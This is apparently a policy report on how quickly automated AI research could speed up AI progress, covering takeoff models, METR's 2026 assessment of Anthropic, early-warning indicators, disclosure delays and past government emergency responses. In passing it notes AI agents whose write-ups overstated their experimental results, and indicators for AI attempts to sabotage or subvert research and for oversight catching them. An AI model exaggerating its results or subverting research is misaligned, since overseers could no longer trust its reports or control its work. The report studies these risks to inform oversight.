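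The November update partly answers Ord. In the median simulation among those that fit METR's estimate, AI's research taste already matched a typical researcher's by September 2026. But the update infers this from the speed of progress. Nobody observed AI choosing experiments that well, and choosing good experiments isn't the same as inventing a new architecture. Ord himself finds an intelligence explosion credible and could not rule out transformative AI within nine months.

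In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take automated AI research seriously but don't assume that it leads to superintelligence. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. They argue that how quickly AI affects society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on AI's capabilities.

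Slow change in society might delay many of AI's effects without slowing an explosion inside an AI company, because the explosion would need few outsiders to adopt anything. The gap between checkable and open-ended tasks matters more for how long an explosion would last, and it supports Tadepalli's suggestion that AI could become superhuman at AI research long before it was superhuman at everything else. Christiano replies that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that leave people very little chance of controlling it. A government could therefore face a dangerous system before anyone had built TED-AI.

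### What separates months from years

The value of r matters most when it falls below 1. Ignoring the ceiling, if full automation makes software progress eight times as fast, Davidson and Houlden's doubling rule implies that three years of overall progress would take about three months if r is 2.4, six months if it is 1.2, and more than five and a half years if it is 0.6. The last figure is so much longer because the pace keeps falling after the initial jump when r is below 1.

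The size of the initial jump matters almost as much. If the pace stayed constant afterwards, three years of progress would take three years with a twofold jump, nine months with an eightfold jump and a little over two months with a 32-fold jump. Forecasters who agree that there will be no runaway feedback can therefore still disagree by years about when AI will reach a given level.

Assumptions about compute affect both the size of the jump and r. Davidson and Houlden assume that labour can keep substituting for compute, with diminishing returns but no fixed limit. The AI Futures Model limits what extra coding labour can achieve, and its takeoff lasts about three times as long if compute stops growing in 2029. If useful experiments need ever more chips, the jump would be smaller, r would be lower and the acceleration would probably end early.

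Some of the remaining spread arises because the forecasters are measuring different things. Erdil's median date for full automation, 2040, is a forecast of when an explosion would start, not how long it would last. The forecasts also have different end points, since three years of progress might come well before superintelligence, and an AI that is superhuman only at research might come well before TED-AI.

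The table compares how much time each forecast allows after full automation of AI research. If a forecast measures from an earlier point, its full length is only an upper limit on that time.

| Forecast | Clock starts | Clock stops | Chips | Time after full automation of AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Full automation | Ten times the starting pace | Fixed | 17 months |
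| Davidson and Houlden | Full automation | 3 years of progress within the period | Fixed | About 60% chance within 1 year, 40% within 4 months |
| Davidson and Houlden | Full automation | 10 years of progress within the period | Fixed | About 20% chance within 1 year, 10% within 4 months |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, *AI 2027* | Full automation of coding | Superintelligence | Roughly fixed | Less than 12 months |
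| AI Futures Model, Kokotajlo's parameters | Automated Coder | Superintelligence | Growing | Less than 16 months |
| Same model, compute frozen from 2029 | Automated Coder | Superintelligence | Fixed | Up to 4 years |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | November 2026 | TED-AI | Growing | 35–65% chance of less than 14 months |
| Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence | Growing | About a one-in-three chance of less than 12 months |
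| Erdil | November 2026 | Software explosion | Fixed | 10–20% chance of less than 3 years |
| Naam | Full automation | None | Not specified | No explosion unless the loop is 5–10 times stronger |

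## Models in which a visible speed-up comes first

AI takes over research tasks one at a time, which leaves researchers more time for the remaining tasks, so progress should speed up before AI can do all of them. The speed-up could give a government months or years of warning before full automation, if it is gradual enough and somebody outside the AI company can see it.

### What partial automation does to the pace

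In the simplest case, AI does a share f of the research work instantly and people do the rest as slowly as before. A project that used to take 100 days then takes 100 × (1 − f) days, so

pace = 1/(1 − f)

Automating half of the research work doubles the pace of research, and automating 90% makes it ten times as fast. The pace doubles each time the remaining human work halves, so going from 90% to 95% automation speeds research up by the same factor as automating the first half did.

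The table adds two variations. In one, AI does its share 30 times as fast as people instead of instantly. In the other, experiments took up a quarter of the original project and AI can't shorten them. The last column assumes that AI takes over another two percentage points of the human work every month.

| Human work automated | Pace if AI is instant | Pace if AI is 30 times as fast | Pace if AI is instant but experiments aren't | Months to full automation |
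|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 25 |
| 80% | 5 | 4.4 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 90% | 10 | 7.7 | 3.1 | 5 |
| 98% | 50 | 19 | 3.8 | 1 |
| 100% | No limit | 30 | 4 | 0 |

If AI does its tasks instantly, the pace takes 25 months to double, and a government that acts then has another 25 months until full automation. If it waits until the pace has risen tenfold, it has five months. When the pace is k times its starting level, 50/k months are left. This has the same form as the t*/k rule, but measures the time until full automation. Most of the speed-up also comes at the end if AI is 30 times as fast as people, with the pace rising from 7.7 to 30 times its starting level in the last five months. Slow experiments make the speed-up more even, because the last human tasks no longer account for most of the time that research still takes.

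It is easy to overestimate f, which measures tasks by the time they used to take. A company where AI writes four-fifths of the code hasn't necessarily automated four-fifths of its research. The 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI at Anthropic would correspond to an f of about 41%. The formula assumes that research needs its tasks in fixed proportions. If researchers can use quickly written code to save time on other tasks, for example by testing ideas instead of thinking them through, the speed-up will be larger than the formula implies.

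### How sudden the change would be

Davidson and colleagues, writing for Forethought, distinguish the "suddenness" of the transition from its "initial speed-up". Suddenness is how many months or years the shift from human-driven to AI-driven progress takes. The initial speed-up is how much faster progress is at the start of the AI-driven period than at the end of the human-driven one. A large speed-up can therefore come with a long warning or almost none.

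Davidson and Houlden's median estimate of the speed-up at full automation is a factor of eight. If the pace rises to that level at a constant percentage rate over two years, it doubles every eight months, and a government that notices the first doubling has 16 months left before full automation. If the same rise takes only two months, the government has about six weeks.

With a longer ramp, however, a company's systems might become dangerous while people were still doing part of the research. The company would make almost seven years' worth of software progress at the old pace during the two-year version, compared with less than seven months' worth during the two-month version.

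A visible speed-up also doesn't prove that an explosion will follow. Davidson and colleagues give about a 50% chance that software progress would keep accelerating by itself after full automation, if people did nothing to slow it. They put the chance at 65% for a feedback loop in which AI designs better chips and 80% for one in which AI and robots build more chips. They put it at about 90% for all three loops together, because the loops reinforce one another.

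### How close AI is to sustaining its own acceleration

Progress could also start to sustain its own acceleration before AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues worked out how much AI would have to contribute for this to happen while the number of human researchers and the stock of chips stayed the same. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

returns to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to better algorithms > 1

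They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. Doubling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. If returns to research are exactly 1, research effort also has to double over those 4.5 points, or grow by roughly 15% per point, to keep progress from slowing. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

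Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. Claude Opus 4.8 is 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive, which works out to 9% per point. To reach the threshold, the staff would have had to become about nine times as productive over that period. Even the fourfold figure is probably too high, and it describes people's own tasks, which are only part of what research needs.

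But the gain per point could have crossed the threshold recently without the average showing it. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, it would be 19% per point. Cunningham and colleagues say the gain per point is probably rising, since the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

The threshold is also uncertain, because it depends on the assumption that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year. If efficiency were growing tenfold a year, as one estimate collected by Cunningham and colleagues suggests, the threshold would fall to about 7% and the 9% estimate would already exceed it. If efficiency were growing 2.5-fold a year, the threshold would be about 18%. In a note published by METR, two members of the team call the calibration "very loose" and say that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.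 The calculation is more useful for deciding what companies should measure than for judging whether they are safely below the threshold.

Crossing the line might also produce only what Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". Suppose two parts of a training process use equal amounts of compute and AI can improve only one. Even if that part ends up needing no compute, the whole process becomes only twice as efficient. Some improvements also have low limits. For example, code that already achieves half of a chip's theoretical performance can get only twice as fast. Officials could therefore see a real acceleration that was about to end.

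### When some tasks resist automation

In the simple case above, even a small amount of human work limits the pace. If AI never learns to do the last 10% of the work, research can't go more than ten times as fast. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that such bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation keeps advancing fast enough. A task that holds research back today won't do so for long if AI takes it over before progress has slowed too much.

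Their model covers several fields of research that improve one another, as well as the money that higher output provides for further research. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a 1% improvement in either software or chips speeds up progress in that field by 0.6% and in the other by 0.5%. Neither field can sustain an acceleration alone, because 0.6 is below 1. But if both improve by 1%, progress in each gets 1.1% faster, and growth accelerates. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, complete automation of software research and just 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity, or infinite growth, within six years. That simulation relies on better hardware and a growing economy, so it doesn't show how long a software explosion would last on a fixed stock of chips.

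The simple case and the growth equation give a rough estimate, which isn't from the paper, of how fast human work has to shrink for progress in software alone to accelerate. If β is 1, every doubling of software quality makes further progress twice as hard. With a fixed human staff, the remaining human work has to halve each time software quality doubles to keep progress steady, and shrink faster for progress to accelerate. If software quality doubles every 4.5 months, people's share of the original work has to fall from 50% to about 3% in 18 months just to keep progress steady.

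At the end of those 18 months, the company would be doing research 32 times as fast as it could without AI, but its software would be improving no faster than before. Someone watching for a gradual speed-up would see nothing unusual. If AI then took over the last 3% of the work, the pace could jump without any earlier rise. In practice, companies have also been hiring and buying chips, so they need less automation to keep progress steady.

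Chan and colleagues note that there are no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would hold back research. Tadepalli suggests that some of this could be measured by comparing growth in the share of tasks AI can do, and in its efficiency on them, with growth in research inputs. A government would need these figures well before full automation, because afterwards no resistant tasks would be left to measure.

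### When the ramp is short or hidden

A new method could remove most of the gradual speed-up. If a single new model raised the automated share from 50% to 95%, the pace in the simple case would go from 2 to 20 as soon as the company started using it. Cunningham and colleagues describe one way this might happen. AI that was good only at improving benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from very little data and keeps learning while in use, which would quickly make AI useful for much more.

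A company could also reach a high level of automation without anyone outside noticing, because it uses new systems internally first. The delay before release matters more as progress speeds up. If a company is progressing at ten times the baseline pace and releases each model three months after starting to use it, the released model is 30 months of baseline progress behind the company's best one. Outsiders could still see public models improving quickly, but they would be seeing only the early part of the speed-up.

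Some gains might never reach released products. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which affect the rest of the economy. The feedback loop needs only narrow capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues expect these to accelerate first, mainly in areas such as software and mathematics where AI can check its own answers. Products for other kinds of work might hardly change.

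Economic statistics would be even less useful as a warning. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Over those years, AI went from helping with snippets of code to doing substantial parts of AI research.

### Measurements that could give early notice

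In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 indicators, most of which would need data from inside AI companies. They describe tests of AI's research ability as leading indicators and warn that many of the others record automation that has already happened. The timings below extend that distinction to all 14 indicators, based on when the thing each one measures would change.

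| Indicator | What it would show | When it would give notice |
|---|---|---|
| AI's scores on AI research tasks | Which work AI could take over | Early |
| AI alone compared with people and with mixed teams | Whether people still add anything | Early |
| List of actions AI may take without approval | How much independence the company plans to give AI | Early, if the company updates it before use |
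| Staff surveys on AI use and productivity | How much researchers think AI helps | During the ramp |
| AI's role in major research decisions | Whether AI is starting to set the direction | During the ramp |
| How researchers spend their time | Whether they are moving from doing work to checking it | During the ramp |
| How the company divides its compute | Whether more of it runs AI researchers | During the ramp |
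| Compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance | How fast software is improving | Late |
| Compute as a share of research spending | Whether machines are replacing labour | Late |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Whether the company needs fewer people | Late |
| Tests of whether oversight catches deliberate sabotage | How well the company could detect subversion | Measures oversight, not pace |
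| Tests for misaligned behaviour | How much oversight AI needs | Measures oversight, not pace |
| Defects in AI-produced work | What human review is missing | Late, and measures oversight |
| Real attempts by AI to subvert research | Whether the risk has materialised | Late, and measures oversight |

The early indicators are the least precise. Tests leave out much of what makes real research difficult, such as unclear goals and coordination between projects, so high scores can show that automation is getting closer but not how close it is. Tests also can't measure further improvement once AI reaches the top scores, as Claude Opus 4.6 had done by early 2026 on all of Anthropic's tests of hacking ability.

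Efficiency measurements are better evidence that progress has accelerated, but they can only be made after the improvements have happened, and accurate measurements may require training extra models. Surveying staff is cheaper and could include asking researchers how much faster they expect progress to be over the next six months, but people often misjudge how much AI helps them.

Some of the late indicators could be misleading. The number of researchers may rise until shortly before full automation, because people become more valuable while AI still needs them for a few tasks. A rise in compute's share of spending could result from more automation, but also from bigger training runs or more expensive chips.

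Chan and colleagues point out a more basic problem with the indicators. If AI has automated everything except high-level research direction, they will show a lot of automation but perhaps little acceleration. When AI takes over that last task, progress might speed up dramatically while most of the indicators barely move. In the simple formula, too, going from 98% to 99% automation doubles the pace. AI's role in major decisions may therefore deserve more attention than the total amount of work it does.

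Governments would also have difficulty getting the data. Chan and colleagues suggest that they set up confidential reporting for four of the indicators: AI's role in major decisions, attempts at subversion, the division of compute and compute's share of spending. None of these is among the earliest signs, so officials would still need the results of capability tests, including tests of models that companies have not released. To avoid government intervention, companies might also understate how much they have automated, though outside auditors could help detect this.

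Even with accurate figures, officials would still have to decide when to act. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in a single year. That doubling corresponds to 50% automation in the simple case. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed levels at which its published automation metrics would trigger limits. Without such levels, officials could watch progress speed up for months while still arguing about whether the acceleration was steep enough to justify a halt.

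## Measurements inside AI companies in 2026

Progress at Anthropic had probably begun to accelerate by late 2026. METR found that the pace there had doubled, which led forecasters to bring their dates forward. Outsiders can check very little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The finding comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it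 free access to its models.

Overall, METR judges that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes this judgement to most, but not all, of the METR staff who worked on the assessment.

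The estimate depends a lot on which models METR includes and how it analyses the scores.

| Way of estimating | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would exaggerate the later improvement. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would make its recent models look weaker in the comparison than they are.

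METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, that share implies the 1.7-fold speed-up from AI that Lifland and colleagues used. If the pace is only 1.4 times the old one, the speed-up from AI is about 1.3-fold. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but it thinks factors other than AI contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025.

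METR also looked for obstacles that would stop progress from accelerating further and found no obvious ones for the coming year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). This finding may matter more to a government than the current pace, but readers can't examine the reasoning because Anthropic redacted the details of the bottlenecks.

The redactions also cover estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts for future models and several important intermediate measures. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR was free to share its main conclusions and to disclose that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence behind them. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a reader with full access might still be uncertain.

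Partway through the investigation, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between improving its models and making them safe. METR acknowledges that criticising a company's redactions could affect its future access. METR also disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the team member's work.

### How the index works and what it leaves out

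The 1.9 figure comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models on a single scale even if they have taken different tests. The method resembles the one examiners use to compare students who have sat different exams. Every model has a capability, C, and every benchmark has a difficulty, D. Epoch AI chooses the values that best explain all the scores together, using the formula

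expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If a is 0.2, a model 10 points more capable should score 88%, one 20 points more capable 98%, and one 30 points more capable 99.8%. The last 10 points hardly change the score, so a benchmark that models have nearly mastered says little about which of them is better. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly in this state.

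*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum thread that redraws METR's chart, puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year. Dividing that by 1.9 gives about 15 points a year before October 2025. On Epoch AI's original index, a doubling of algorithmic efficiency corresponds to about 4.5 points. If the same holds for Anthropic's points, its models' yearly improvement used to equal the gain from a tenfold increase in effective compute, and now equals the gain from a nearly 90-fold increase. The tenfold figure agrees with the usual estimate for the field.

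The index combines the effects of better software, more compute and better data. It can't show what caused an improvement, so METR had to judge AI's share of any improvement from other evidence. The index also covers mainly tasks with clear answers. Skill at choosing a research direction or noticing that an experiment addresses the wrong question hardly affects the scores, although these may be among the last parts of research that AI takes over. METR is unsure how closely the scores track broader real-world ability.

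### Whether AI caused the acceleration

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread started in 2024. The best models across all companies began to improve about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models. That acceleration came almost entirely from OpenAI. Anthropic's rate of improvement didn't double until late 2025. Its acceleration may therefore have come from large-scale reinforcement learning, as OpenAI's had a year earlier, with coding agents contributing little.

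Epoch AI also found that the 2024 acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. This shift to reasoning models would also explain METR's lower estimate. If OpenAI had already made the jump in 2024, including all developers in the comparison raises the baseline rate of progress, so Anthropic's later jump looks smaller. Davidson, too, thinks part of the recent acceleration came from reinforcement learning making progress easier.

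METR concluded only that AI is responsible for most of the *current* acceleration, which is compatible with this. But Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for that conclusion, and the public chart would look much the same whether AI or a one-time change in training caused the acceleration. Future scores could help show which did. If it was the change in training, Anthropic's pace should settle at about twice the old one. If it was AI, the pace should keep rising as the models get better at research, unless harder problems cancel out the gain.

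Another possibility is a one-time jump with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the scores of public models alone could support this reading, but argues that the unreleased models in METR's chart rule it out. dprkay finds that a jump followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before also fits the data quite well, which would mean that Anthropic's pace rose even if there was a jump.

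A speed-up at Anthropic is therefore likely, but its size and cause are less certain than the headline figure suggests. Specialists without inside information had expected a much smaller one. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Doubling overall progress requires researchers to get much more than twice as much done. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimates the increase in three steps.

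First, overall progress comes from both software and training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double, and Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Second, finding software improvements takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, the speed of software progress rises with the square root of labour, so researchers need to get four to nine times as much done. Third, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so this increase in researchers' output has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. That brings Cotra's estimate of the increase needed for late 2026 to about tenfold. Researchers would do everything ten times as fast, including reading and thinking, which is worth more than having ten times as many researchers.

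The result is sensitive to METR's estimate because the second step squares the software speedup derived from it. Suppose software used to provide half of all progress. If overall progress is now 1.9 times as fast, software must be improving 2.8 times as fast, which takes almost eight times the labour before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. If overall progress is 1.4 times as fast, software is improving 1.8 times as fast, which takes about three times the labour.

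Labour would also have to increase more if it can't easily replace compute. In the production function used earlier, with equal weights and ρ at −0.4, a 2.8-fold software speed-up requires about 17 times the labour. With ρ at −1, no amount of labour could produce that speed-up. This illustrates Davidson's point that METR's result is evidence against the tightest compute bottlenecks.

Anthropic's staff informally report about a twelvefold increase from the company's internal models, close to Cotra's estimate. But when Anthropic reported a fourfold gain in April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputed that AI helped as much as having staff work four times as fast at everything.

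The amount of code written gives a rougher check. Anthropic reported that its engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used the figure in several standard economic models and concluded that coding agents alone must have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with it. Given these estimates, it is hard to doubt that AI has produced some speed-up, but it could be anywhere from about twofold to twelvefold.

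### Anthropic's early-warning threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which is met when the pace of progress doubles or is expected to double. According to Cotra, in the version that took effect in July 2026, the doubling is measured against the fastest pace Anthropic sustained before AI contributed much to research, and the automation of research must be a plausible cause of the increase.

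In its risk report of 14 August, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe the speed had doubled (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). The private version, which METR read, was less definite. According to Brinsa, it gave a central estimate of just under two times, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, though the company also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

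In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a companion to the main assessment, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. In the same week, Anthropic said in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra interprets the evidence as showing that Anthropic had already met it.

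This disagreement is about a small difference in a very imprecise quantity. With an estimate of 1.9 and an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, the true value could be above or below 2. A threshold like this needs a rule for uncertain cases, such as treating it as crossed once there is a substantial chance that it has been. Without such a rule, a company can wait for better measurements while progress keeps accelerating.

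Anthropic's earlier report, from February, had weaker evidence. METR (2026) reviewed it in May and concluded that it did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. The company had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation, a pattern METR reported six months later. METR still agreed that the risk was low, because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that much of the February case also depended on internal tests and monitoring that the public could not see.

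### What AI can do with little help

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures that suggest rapid automation of their research. Anthropic estimates that AI did 1% of its research work with only high-level supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI looks at research tasks that staff gave to agents and that would take a person two to four hours. It estimates that the agents completed 46% of these without help in October, up from 23% in March.

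Anthropic's percentage is a share of its research work, while OpenAI's is a success rate on tasks of a certain length. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users, so the overall success rate could change simply because staff started handing over easier or harder tasks.

Anthropic's figure may also have risen faster than AI's real contribution. If a model usually needed one correction per task and then stopped needing it, many tasks would move into the high-level category at once, although people would save only a little more time on each. Automating 26% of research would raise its pace only 1.35-fold in the simple case described earlier, even if AI did none of that work before and now does it instantly. For researchers' output to rise tenfold, AI would have to do 90% of their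 old work. Anthropic's 26% and Cotra's estimate can both be right only if most of the time saved comes from work that people still supervise closely.

AI has also improved quickly on Anthropic's internal tests. Tom's Hardware reports that in May 2026 Claude succeeded at 76% of the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, 50 percentage points more than six months earlier. In a test of speeding up training code, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. Nobody outside the company had audited these results, and faster code shortens only part of a research project.

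Outside researchers found much weaker results when they gave AI more open-ended work. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method that matched a recent human-invented one they had not seen. The agents spent thousands of dollars on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the problem, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence of inventiveness.

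Kirgis and colleagues found a similar gap in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents two research questions that human researchers had worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

These experiments cover only three research problems, and companies can give their agents better models and far more compute. Still, the experiments suggest that in mid-2026 AI was much better at carrying out research than at deciding what would count as a good result. METR similarly heard at Anthropic that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it might soon.

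This is consistent with a doubling of the pace, because people can choose the ideas while AI carries them out much faster. But it means Anthropic had reached the faster pace well before full automation.

### Why measurement is getting harder

On 20 November METR published results from its own tests of public models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

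One of METR's main measures is the time horizon, the length of the tasks a model can complete with a given reliability. METR measures length by how long a task takes a skilled person, so longer tasks are more expensive to calibrate. If three people each did a hundred week-long tasks, the tests would require 300 weeks of expert work, or about six years for one person.

Faster progress also makes tests go out of date sooner. If the best model scores 50% on a benchmark and a is 0.2 as before, progress of 15 points a year would raise the top score to about 82% after six months and 95% after a year. At 29 points a year, the top score would reach those levels in about half the time, so test designers would have to produce harder replacements about twice as often.

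Open-ended research tasks avoid the problem of perfect scores, but they have no answer key, so experts have to read the results, as they did for Kirgis and colleagues. The experts can't rely on the agents' own descriptions if the agents exaggerate, as they did in Epoch AI's experiment. Expert review takes time, so measurement may become slower just when governments need it to be faster.

### How long the public waits

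The dates of these reports roughly show how long a change inside a company stays hidden. Anthropic's August report covered the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The report also disclosed an internal model that the company had no plans to release and that outsiders could not have tested.

| Information | State of affairs on | Public on | Delay |
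|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own account of its progress | 15 July | 14 August | 30 days |
| METR's view that the threshold may already have been crossed | 15 July | 5 November | 113 days |
| What METR saw during its visit | 12 August to 29 October | 5 November | 7 to 85 days |
| OpenAI's success rate on research tasks | October | 18 November | 18 to 48 days |

The companies' own figures thus took about two and a half to seven weeks to appear, and an independent judgement of Anthropic's figures took nearly four months. Other checks by METR had similar delays. Its review of Anthropic's February report came out ten to fourteen weeks after the report itself. In October, METR described weaknesses that had existed three months earlier in OpenAI's monitoring of its AI agents. News organisations add almost no further delay. AP (2026) reported METR's finding about Anthropic on the day METR published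 it.

Anthropic's public report in August was faster but less informative than the other source. Someone who relied on it would have concluded that the company was still below its threshold. The public learned only 83 days later that this was doubtful.

A change in the trend takes even longer to establish. Anthropic's acceleration began in about October 2025, but METR didn't publish its estimate until thirteen months later. Earlier hints included the productivity gains that staff reported in April. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also published an estimate of at least 1.5-fold with Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report. Some of this delay is unavoidable, because nobody can tell a lasting acceleration from a few good months until there are enough models to compare.

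A delay of 113 days conceals more than seven months of progress at the old pace if progress is now twice as fast, and about three years if it is ten times as fast.

Future delays could also be longer, since these reports depended on companies agreeing to publish figures or give METR access. A government with its own access to company data could avoid some of the wait, but it would still need time to interpret the data. If officials had received METR's findings when its visit ended on 29 October, they would have had them only a week before the public. If they had been able to analyse Anthropic's internal figures from 15 July onwards, they might have had a warning up to sixteen weeks before the public.

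## How quickly governments have acted in past emergencies

Records of five past emergencies show how long governments can take to respond to a warning. The timeline for each emergency has four points: the first sign that something was wrong, official recognition of the danger, the binding order, and the order taking effect. Recognition means that the responsible officials accepted that there was a danger, even if they had not yet decided to stop anything.

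### The closing of US airspace in 2001

On 11 September 2001, American Airlines Flight 11 stopped answering air traffic controllers at about 8:14 a.m. According to *Improvising a Homeland Defense*, a reconstruction of the morning by the 9/11 Commission's staff, a controller heard a hijacker's voice about ten minutes later and realised the flight had been hijacked. One hijacking did not justify closing the whole country's airspace, but that changed when a second aircraft hit the World Trade Center at 9:03. Two minutes later, the control centre in Boston confirmed from a recording that the hijackers had said "we have planes", in the plural.

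Controllers stopped the traffic in stages. The New York centre closed its airspace at 9:05. A manager at the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) national Command Center asked headquarters whether to forbid take-offs nationwide, and at 9:25 the Command Center gave the order while headquarters was still discussing it. At 9:42 the Command Center learned from television that an aircraft had hit the Pentagon. Its national operations manager, Ben Sliney, then ordered every aircraft in the air to land at the nearest airport. Nobody had given such an order before. The aviation news service AIN (2007) reports that the Command Center improvised its response using common sense and the best information it had.

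With more than 4,500 aircraft in the air, carrying out the order took longer than deciding on it. According to *Shutting Down the Sky* (Dwyre, 2021), which is based on FAA records, the last commercial and private flights had landed by 12:16 p.m. A chronology from AIN (2007) lists the final civilian landing at 2:07 p.m. The response therefore took about four hours from the first signal by Dwyre's figure, or six by AIN's.

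### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Suspicion soon fell on MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a pilot's command. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, the FAA had already decided that Boeing would have to change the software when it issued an emergency directive eight days after the crash. The directive reminded pilots how to respond if the nose went down by itself.

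On 3 December 2018, FAA analysts estimated that if Boeing didn't fix the 737 MAX, there would be more than 15 further fatal crashes over about 30 years, in a fleet expected to reach 4,800 aircraft. The FAA let the MAX keep flying because it expected a fix by July 2019.

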